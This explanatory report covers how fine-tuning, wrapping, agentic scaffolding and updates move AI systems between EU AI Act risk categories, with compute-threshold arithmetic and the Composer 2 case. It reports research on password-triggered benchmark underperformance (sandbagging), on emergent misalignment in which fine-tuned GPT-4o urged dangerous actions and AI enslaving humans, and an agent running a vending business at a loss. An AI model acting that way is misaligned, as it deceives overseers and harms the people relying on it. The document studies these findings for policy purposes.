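# How AI systems move between risk categories after fine-tuning, wrapping or agentic scaffolding

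## Risk categories, and the changes that move an AI system between them

An AI risk category determines how much review an AI system gets. Legislators, regulators and companies all set such categories. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants may use similar techniques, but a mistake by the ranking program can keep someone from getting a job, whereas a mistake by the filter makes them miss an email. Most schemes therefore place few or no requirements on the filter's maker and substantial ones on the ranking program's.

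Whoever assigns a risk category relies on facts about the AI system at the time, such as who made it, how large it is and what its maker says it is for. AI systems seldom stay the same afterwards. A company might retrain another company's model on its own data, build a chatbot into a product, let an assistant send emails, or add a function in an update. These changes can leave a system in a category that no longer matches its risk. Whether anyone finds out depends on which events require someone to reassess the system.

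### What sorting saves

Full review is expensive. In the European Union, a company that sells a high-risk AI system will have to run a risk management process, keep logs, control the quality of its data, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the legal requirements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures are second-hand and upper estimates, but even a fraction of that expense would be hard to justify for a low-risk system such as a spam filter.

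When the European Commission prepared its 2021 proposal for an EU AI law, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That share may have changed, since the proposal came before chatbots built on large language models reached a mass public. Companies also classify their own systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) offers risk tiers for AI agents that organisations build for internal use, and its designers hope firms will apply them in purchasing, development reviews and deployment approvals.

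Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, grants that this way of regulating is intuitively appealing but argues that it works only where people can specify the risks in advance and where causes and effects stay stable. This objection applies directly to systems that change. Sorting saves effort because nobody examines the lower-risk classes closely, so a system wrongly placed in one can stay there for a long time.

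### The EU AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the main example of a tiered law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page outlines its four levels. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk either as a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law (Annex I of the Act) or through a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas (Annex III), such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. The third level carries transparency duties, such as a chatbot maker's duty to let people know that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems carry no obligations. General-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products, have separate rules, with extra duties for the most capable. The European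 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved several of the starting dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 February 2025 for the original eight bans, 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 for the transparency rules. A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

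The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards behind them were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) overview (updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. The Act's heaviest review duties therefore do not yet apply to anyone, and there is no record of their enforcement.

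### Models, systems and the firms behind them

Some of these rules apply to models and others to systems, and official documents often don't distinguish clearly between the two. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a distinction after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as its trained parameters (or weights, the numbers set by training) and the architecture that uses them. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface and anything else that connects them to the world.

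By that test, a small add-on of trained weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model is part of the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before a user types anything, is part of the system, and so is a database of documents that the model consults. An AI agent is also a system, because it joins a model to memory, planning software or tools. Commercial usage is looser. Sun and colleagues point out that providers often sell a bundle of model, safety filters and prompts and call the whole thing a "model".

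The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the Act's two main roles. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Providers carry most of the duties, but under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

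A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An assistant that could rank job applicants is therefore not legally a recruitment tool merely because it has that ability. Similarly, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

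### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. An insurer might train a bought-in model on its old letters to customers so that it drafts replies in the house style. This changes the system, but its declared use can stay the same. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 ways to adapt a trained model. They complain that "fine-tuning" can mean updating every parameter, updating some layers, or training a small adapter, and note that the AI Act has no technical definition of the term.

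Wrapping means building a product around a model by adding instructions, documents or an interface, without changing the model's weights. This creates a new system, usually with a new use. For example, a furniture shop wraps a model when it puts a chat window on its website and prompts the model to answer questions about deliveries and returns.

Wrapping a model can change how the system behaves even when the model itself stays the same. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another firm's unmodified language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. According to Sun and colleagues, the court instead examined the altered system prompts, the safety settings and the conversation design, and treated them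 as evidence that the developers had steered the chatbot towards explicit exchanges.

Agentic scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, call tools and act over many steps. With it, an email assistant that used to suggest replies might read the whole inbox, book a train and pay for it. This changes the system, even if the weights and the declared use ("personal assistant") stay the same. The biggest change is in the kinds of mistakes the system can make. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with control over stock and prices. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pressed for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses were small, but a chatbot without tools could only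 have recommended the decisions that caused them.

The most familiar case is a feature added after approval, since software companies update their products all the time. Suppose a regulator has cleared a program that finds fractures in X-rays, and an update makes it flag suspected tumours as well. The update changes the system and widens its use. The weights may or may not change, because the vendor might add a second model or just switch on an output that the existing model could already produce.

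Whether such an update needs fresh review often depends on what the maker planned and documented beforehand, so identical updates can be treated differently. Under EU law, a change to a marketed system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the result as a "new" system that requires a new assessment. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a change plan together with a medical device. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that later modifications such as retraining then need no new submission if they follow the plan's protocol and meet its acceptance criteria.

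Finally, a system's use can change even if none of its files do, as when a manager starts pasting CVs into a general chatbot. A technical description of a change is therefore not enough to determine the system's risk category. Afdideh and colleagues likewise say of their 48 techniques that whether new certification is needed depends on the intended purpose, the risk and the applicable legal route.

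### Four kinds of review trigger

A review trigger is a fact or event that obliges someone to classify or assess a system again. Triggers depend on different kinds of facts, and the AI Act contains examples of each kind.

- A provenance-based trigger depends on who made a model, where it came from or how someone acquired it. The rule that a firm becomes a provider when it puts its name on a high-risk system is of this kind.
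- A purpose-based trigger depends on the use that the maker or user declares. The Annex III list works this way.
- A compute-based trigger depends on the amount of computation in training or modification, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has top-level capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Commission guidelines apply a one-third rule to firms that modify other firms' models.
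- A capability-based trigger depends on what a system does in tests, or on how far its behaviour has moved, which some researchers propose to measure as a distance. The Commission can place a model in the top class for its capabilities or impact even if it falls below the compute threshold.

The table applies each trigger to the four changes and gives the conditions under which a new review would start.

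| Change | Provenance | Purpose | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes if another firm does it, no if the original maker does | Only if the declared use changes | Only if the training run is large | Yes, if tests cover the altered behaviour |
| Wrapping | Yes, if a new firm's name goes on the product | Only if the product has a sensitive declared use | No, since nobody trains anything | Yes for tests of the finished product, no for tests of the bare model |
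| Agentic scaffolding | No, if the same firm adds the tools | No, if the product remains an "assistant" on paper | No | Yes, if testers give the model the same tools |
| Feature added after approval | No, since the maker is the same | Yes, if the maker declares the new use | Rarely | Yes, if someone tests again after the update |

Compute is the weakest measure here, and it misses some changes even among fine-tuning and related techniques. Afdideh and colleagues relay the argument that some techniques substantially change a model's behaviour with negligible compute, such as knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts inside a model, and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals while it runs. The practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before a large training run begins.

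Capability looks best in the table, but every entry in that column depends on someone running the right test on the right version. Developers can also rig tests. Yew and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuned language models performed at a chosen level on a benchmark depending on whether the prompt contained a password. A firm that wanted a lighter category would have a motive to do something similar.

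### Three ways a category goes wrong

The simplest failure is that a system changes and nobody reassesses its risk category. The European Commission says that, in principle, the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications. High-risk systems are the exception, because their providers must anticipate changes and may need a renewed assessment. But the test for substantial modification compares a system with its initial conformity assessment, which a system in a lower risk category never had. Its provider has to notice unprompted that the system's purpose has become high-risk.

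Agents make the problem harder even within the high-risk tier, because their behaviour can change without a discrete update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider who cannot detect and describe this drift cannot tell whether the system is still within the bounds of its original assessment. One remedy is to tie review to events that a firm can observe. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* suggests reassessing a tool when it gains new integrations, moves to a different deployment model or gets access to other data. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to data, alert thresholds and risk controls among those that matter when assessing high-risk systems.

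A system can also end up in the wrong category because someone describes it to fit one with lighter requirements, even if the system itself has not changed. Yew and colleagues borrow the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its intent. In their example, Chrysler designed a 2001 model so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck, with less burdensome requirements than a passenger car. They suggest that an AI provider could state its intended uses very narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond them inherits the provider's duties. A seller of classroom software could market it as general-purpose AI with education as one of many uses. A deployer could adjust a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning and then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

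These are mostly predictions. The paper dates from 2025, and its authors acknowledge that there was little documentation of such conduct under the Act. A doubtful label may also be an honest mistake. Yew and colleagues relay a criticism that the Act's standard for when a deployer takes on a provider's duties is not "measurable and discernible". If the standard is that unclear, a firm can honestly misjudge whether it applies, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the firm chose its description in bad faith.

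Changes in the law can also move the boundaries between categories, as the Digital Omnibus did in both directions. The ninth ban made some previously lawful image generators illegal from 2 December 2026. The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Under the new text, a system whose sole function is user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose that counts. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as relocating the protection rather than removing it. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

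High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply on the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements for years, while an identical tool released a month later would have to meet them all.

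## Fine-tuning another company's model: the EU's one-third compute rule

The AI Act's preamble mentions that firms can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when a company that retrains another company's model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, set conditions for downstream modifiers, meaning firms that change a model made by someone else. These conditions depend mainly on how much computation the change took.

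### The test and its number

According to the Commission, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models.) The Commission's "indicative criterion" for applying this capability-based test is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most firms will rely on this threshold because it is the only part of the test they can calculate.

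Many companies do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose 10^23 because it treats a model above that level as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

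These fallbacks are nearly always stricter than the main rule, because each is a third of the lowest compute that a model in its class would normally have. A firm that modifies a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it knows the original figure, but only a tenth of that if it doesn't. The gap between the two fallbacks is also strange, because a firm that doesn't know a model's training compute can use a hundred times as much compute to modify a model with systemic risk as to modify one without, even though the Act regulates models with systemic risk more heavily.

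The new provider's duties after crossing the threshold also depend on the original model. Normally it has to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data, but these rules don't require it to test whether the modified model is safe. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

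The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A stricter draft, and an exception for the original provider

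Three months earlier, the Commission's AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed fixed thresholds for all modifiers: about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Each was a third of the compute at which a model entered the relevant class, which the draft set at 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. The Commission then switched from a fixed amount to a share of the original model's compute, which for most models allows far more retraining. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, mistakenly describes the modification threshold as unchanged.

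The Commission justifies the relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would therefore let the modifier of a small model add much more data than the modifier of a large one. This is a good reason to adjust for the model's size. But training compute also depends on the amount of original training data, so the relative rule allows more compute for modifying a model that was trained on more data. It isn't obvious why a model trained on 30 trillion words and word fragments should need twice as much retraining as one of the same size trained on 15 trillion before its behaviour changes significantly.

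Under the draft, a modifier would also take on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP but the original training and the modification together exceeded it. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed those risks, since the original provider had no duty to. The final rules for modifiers omit this test, but an annex partly restores it by instructing developers that start from existing weights to include the compute used to train those weights when estimating their own model's cumulative total.

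Under the draft, later training by the original provider could also create a "distinct model" with separate documentation once it passed the same fixed thresholds. The final guidelines instead treat anything the original provider does after the large pre-training run (the main training run, which builds a model's general abilities) as part of the same model's life cycle, whether before or after release. According to Orrick, the compute threshold for new models now applies only to downstream actors.

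The original provider still has to keep its documentation up to date, and if its model has systemic risk, it must assess the risks continuously. It must also track whether its cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP. But additional training, however extensive, does not make it the provider of a new model. A firm therefore has to establish who is modifying the model before it can apply the one-third rule. This is not always clear, because many companies fine-tune a commercial model through the original provider's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission says that such cases need individual assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the one-third threshold does not apply.

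### A small fine-tune

The guidelines give a standard approximation for the training compute of large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads in training. The factor of 6 is used because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

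Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a bought-in model that has 8 billion parameters and was trained by its maker on 15 trillion tokens. The original training compute was about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The insurer trains the model on 10,000 old letters to customers, each 500 tokens long, and runs through them three times, for 15 million tokens in total. This takes about 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, one millionth of the original compute.

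The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison because the insurer trains the same model as the original developer. For ordinary fine-tuning, the one-third rule therefore depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The insurer would need 5 trillion tokens, or about 10 billion letters, to reach the threshold. If the insurer did not know the original compute and had to use the fallback for less advanced models, its run would still be about 46,000 times too small.

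The draft would have exempted this insurer too. The two versions differ for larger projects, such as training the same 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of legal or medical text. That takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but less than 1% of the model's original training compute.

### Composer 2, a heavily retrained product

When the guidelines came out, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet its criterion. A clear candidate appeared eight months later, in March 2026, when Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor advertised the model's "frontier-level coding intelligence" without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. On 19 March, a user pointed to a model identifier suggesting that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot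 AI (post reproduced by Dataconomy). Cursor then confirmed this. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and described the use of its model as part of an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The user had called Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5" with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts score. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, replied that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes the rest to Cursor's own training. If this is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original developer, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

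*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many components. Moonshot built it on an earlier model. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team) reports that this earlier model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* puts the additional training at about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, plus some smaller stages. If these figures do not overlap, the total is roughly 32 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

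Using Kimi K2.5's total parameter count instead of its active count would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the 10^25 line for systemic risk. The guidelines define the parameters in the formula as the model's total, but they offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A footnote in the draft specified active parameters. Active parameters are the right choice because the purpose is to count the operations the hardware performed, and most of the model is not used for any given token.

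On this estimate, the threshold for modifying Kimi K2.5 is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor used about 1.8 × 10^25. The Cursor Research Team give no total in FLOP in the main text of their report, so this figure depends on Robinson's rounded fraction and on published token counts. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and it is unclear whether that compute qualifies. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute counted.

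Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, although the estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. Adding Cursor's share brings the total to about 2.4 × 10^25. If the annex counts the compute used to train inherited weights, as it appears to, Composer 2 would be presumed to have systemic risk, and Cursor would have had to notify the Commission before selling it in the EU. This conclusion holds even if Robinson's fraction is quite inaccurate, since the total would stay above 10^25 as long as the base accounted for less than 60% of it.

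Cursor could contest this by trying to show that a specialised coding model does not perform a wide enough range of tasks to be general-purpose. The AI Office's draft guidelines gave a model trained only on code as an example where that argument might succeed. The final guidelines drop the example and specify that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also began as a general model, so it would be hard to show that it had lost its other abilities. Cursor could also accept that the model is general-purpose but present evidence that it does not match the most advanced models. That would be awkward, because Cursor's own technical report describes Composer 2's accuracy as competitive with the strongest frontier models.

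The retraining changed what the model could do. The Cursor Research Team first continued its pre-training on a large dataset that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor environment. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, an internal test built from the company's own engineering work, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 with Cursor's testing software. The gain was small on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot had reported 73.0 for its own model. The Commission's expectation that this much compute brings a significant change was correct here, though the size of the change depends heavily on the test.

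Cursor went further with its next version, Composer 2.5, which it built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, more than five times the compute used for the original training. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The one-third rule is irrelevant to a model trained from scratch, because the developer is its provider. By December 2026, SpaceX had renamed the Cursor product Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

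The table applies the final rule and the April 2025 draft to these examples. It also includes Moonshot's own training of Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2, counting only the 15 trillion tokens of additional text and image training.

| Change | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of original compute | Final guidelines | April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 letters | 7.2 × 10^17 | 0.0001% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
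| Firm trains the same model on 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% | Not a provider | Provider |
| Cursor turns Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | about 300% | Provider | Provider |
| Cursor turns Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5 | about 3.4 × 10^25 | about 570% | Provider | Provider |
| Moonshot turns Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 | about 2.9 × 10^24 | about 97% | Probably the same model | Distinct model |

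The last row is uncertain because training on 15 trillion tokens is arguably a new large pre-training run, which would start a new life cycle. If it is not, Moonshot could nearly double a model's training without creating a new model, while another firm would become a provider after using a third of the original training compute.

Composer 2 also shows that companies have conflicting incentives when they report their compute. Robinson was answering critics who thought that Cursor had merely repackaged someone else's model, so a large share for Cursor's own training was good publicity. But under the one-third rule a large share also brings legal duties, so a firm worried about those duties would want to report a small one. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which makes no difference for Composer 2 but could for a modification near the threshold.

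### Small training runs with broad effects

The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably change a model significantly. This does not imply that a modification below the threshold won't. In the draft, the AI Office did assume, as of April 2025, that "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk". Fine-tuning experiments give some reason to doubt that small training runs have only small effects.

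The best-known result is "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper of that name and in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous actions or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

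In control experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a similar amount of secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Nor did it when they kept the flawed code but had the users ask for insecure code for a computer security class. All three training runs needed about the same compute, so nobody could have predicted from compute which one would produce a model that talks about enslaving people.

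OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o or how much data it used, so outsiders can't work out what fraction of the original training this fine-tuning was. But Betley and colleagues also found a weaker form of the effect in an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, and the coding version on several trillion more. If the 6,000 exchanges averaged 500 tokens, a generous assumption for short pieces of code, the fine-tuning used 3 million tokens. That is about one six-millionth of the 18 trillion, so the researchers would have needed two million times as much data to reach the one-third threshold.

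Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to insecure code or large models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, including a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues report in the *Nature* version of their paper that the most affected model gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore an affected model's normal behaviour.

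Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment varies so much from one question to another. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong candidate for a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. More usefully for a regulator, they found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. A developer might eventually be able to use this to see where a planned fine-tune is likely to go wrong. So far the finding covers only one kind of fine-tuning, and a regulator could not yet write it into a rule.

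Most companies do not train their models on deliberately flawed code or bad medical advice, and even the affected GPT-4o answered most questions normally, so these experiments do not show that every small fine-tune is dangerous. It is also debatable whether the Commission's test covers a change like this. The test refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A model that gives malicious advice after fine-tuning has become more likely to use its existing abilities harmfully, but it has not necessarily become more capable or more general. To cover such changes, the Commission would need to consider a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities.

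Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. If it were low enough to make Betley and colleagues the provider of their modified Qwen model, they would have to document what they did, adopt a copyright policy, summarise their 6,000 examples and record any tests they ran. They would not have to carry out adversarial testing, because the Act requires it only for models with systemic risk and theirs would be well below 10^25 FLOP. The documentation might help a careful customer see that the training data was full of security flaws, but it would not require anyone to test the model on unrelated questions.

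### OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight models

The Commission places duties on those who heavily modify systemic-risk models because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" the change in risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the risks of modifications below the threshold, which create no new provider, and should plan for them.

OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, before it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models. Because anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, and the company cannot take them back, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared the results with other models.

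The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High" capability, the level at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology evaluations. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached High capability in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to release.

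These results support the one-third rule more than emergent misalignment does. OpenAI made a serious attempt, using its own training technology, to move a model into a higher risk class by fine-tuning it, and failed. One would expect this if a model's most dangerous abilities come mainly from pre-training, which is expensive and which compute measures fairly well. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, covered only two areas, and compared the results with the models of mid-2025. A stronger base model might need only a little fine-tuning to reach the same risk class. Wallace and colleagues also were not looking for broad changes in the model's inclinations, which are what Betley and colleagues found.

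The two sets of experiments suggest that compute is a better guide to what a model can do than to what it tends to do. A company can change how polite or honest a model is, and which tasks it refuses, with very little training. Adding a dangerous new ability usually takes much more, unless the model was already close to having it.

### Why the Commission chose compute anyway

In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says that its approach may change as technology and the market develop. Its main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it in advance, either from the size of the model and the amount of data or from the number of chips and the hours they will run. A capability test needs a finished model and people who know how to test it. In the draft, the AI Office considered using benchmarks to identify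 general-purpose models but rejected them as still too immature to be reliable.

The rule could also affect many firms. The Stack reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. Each could have many modified versions, most of them made by small teams for narrow purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold on the grounds that most developers should be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". For the few who do become providers, the ordinary duties cover only what they changed.

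This is a reasonable defence for firms like the insurer. Requiring a full technical file for 10,000 letters would cost a lot, and the Commission would learn almost nothing from it. The defence is weaker where a single inexpensive test could reveal a serious problem. Asking a fine-tuned model a few dozen unrelated questions takes minutes, and would have revealed the change in Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o. A regulator could keep the compute threshold for the heavier paperwork and still expect a short behavioural check below it. Hacker and Holweg, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, have proposed more developed ways to measure how far a model has changed.

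The other defence is that the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission can still act if a smaller modification has a large effect. The text gives this some support, since the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But when the Commission defines general-purpose models, it says explicitly that a model below the compute threshold can exceptionally qualify and that one above it can exceptionally fail to. Its rules for modifiers contain no such statement. In its FAQ, the Commission also tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that reads this will reasonably conclude that it is safe below the threshold. The Commission should state explicitly that it can act on smaller modifications if it wants to keep that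 option.

Under the guidelines, a firm can also change a model a great deal without reaching the threshold. The guidelines do not explain how to count successive modifications by different firms, each of which might use 20% of the original compute. They also exclude the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique that trains one model on another's outputs. A modifier could therefore give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one without counting the compute used to train the larger one. There are good reasons for this exclusion, since a modifier may not know how much compute the parent model required, but it weakens the connection between the compute a firm reports and its model's abilities.

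### California's earlier attempt

California came close to adopting a similar threshold in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models", which initially meant models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

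The number was fixed at 30% of the bill's main threshold, regardless of the original model's size, so it resembled the AI Office's draft more than the Commission's final rule. The condition on cost gave small firms additional protection, and they could check it against an invoice.

The more important difference was below the threshold. SB 1047 classed a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor such derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Critics objected that this would discourage companies from releasing open weights, because they would be responsible for changes made by strangers. The EU avoids that objection for ordinary models by placing no comparable duty on their original providers. As a result, nobody has to assess the safety of a modified version unless another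 part of the Act applies, such as the rules for high-risk uses.

The California thresholds would not have applied to Composer 2. Cursor's estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is below the fine-tuning threshold, and Kimi K2.5 is too small to be a covered model. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security.

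## A general-purpose assistant becomes a recruitment tool

The one-third rule concerns companies that retrain a model, but most companies that use AI only buy access to a model or a finished assistant. Whether the resulting system is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose. Recruitment is a good example because Annex III of the Act lists it as a high-risk use, and any general-purpose assistant can read a CV.

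### One model, two uses

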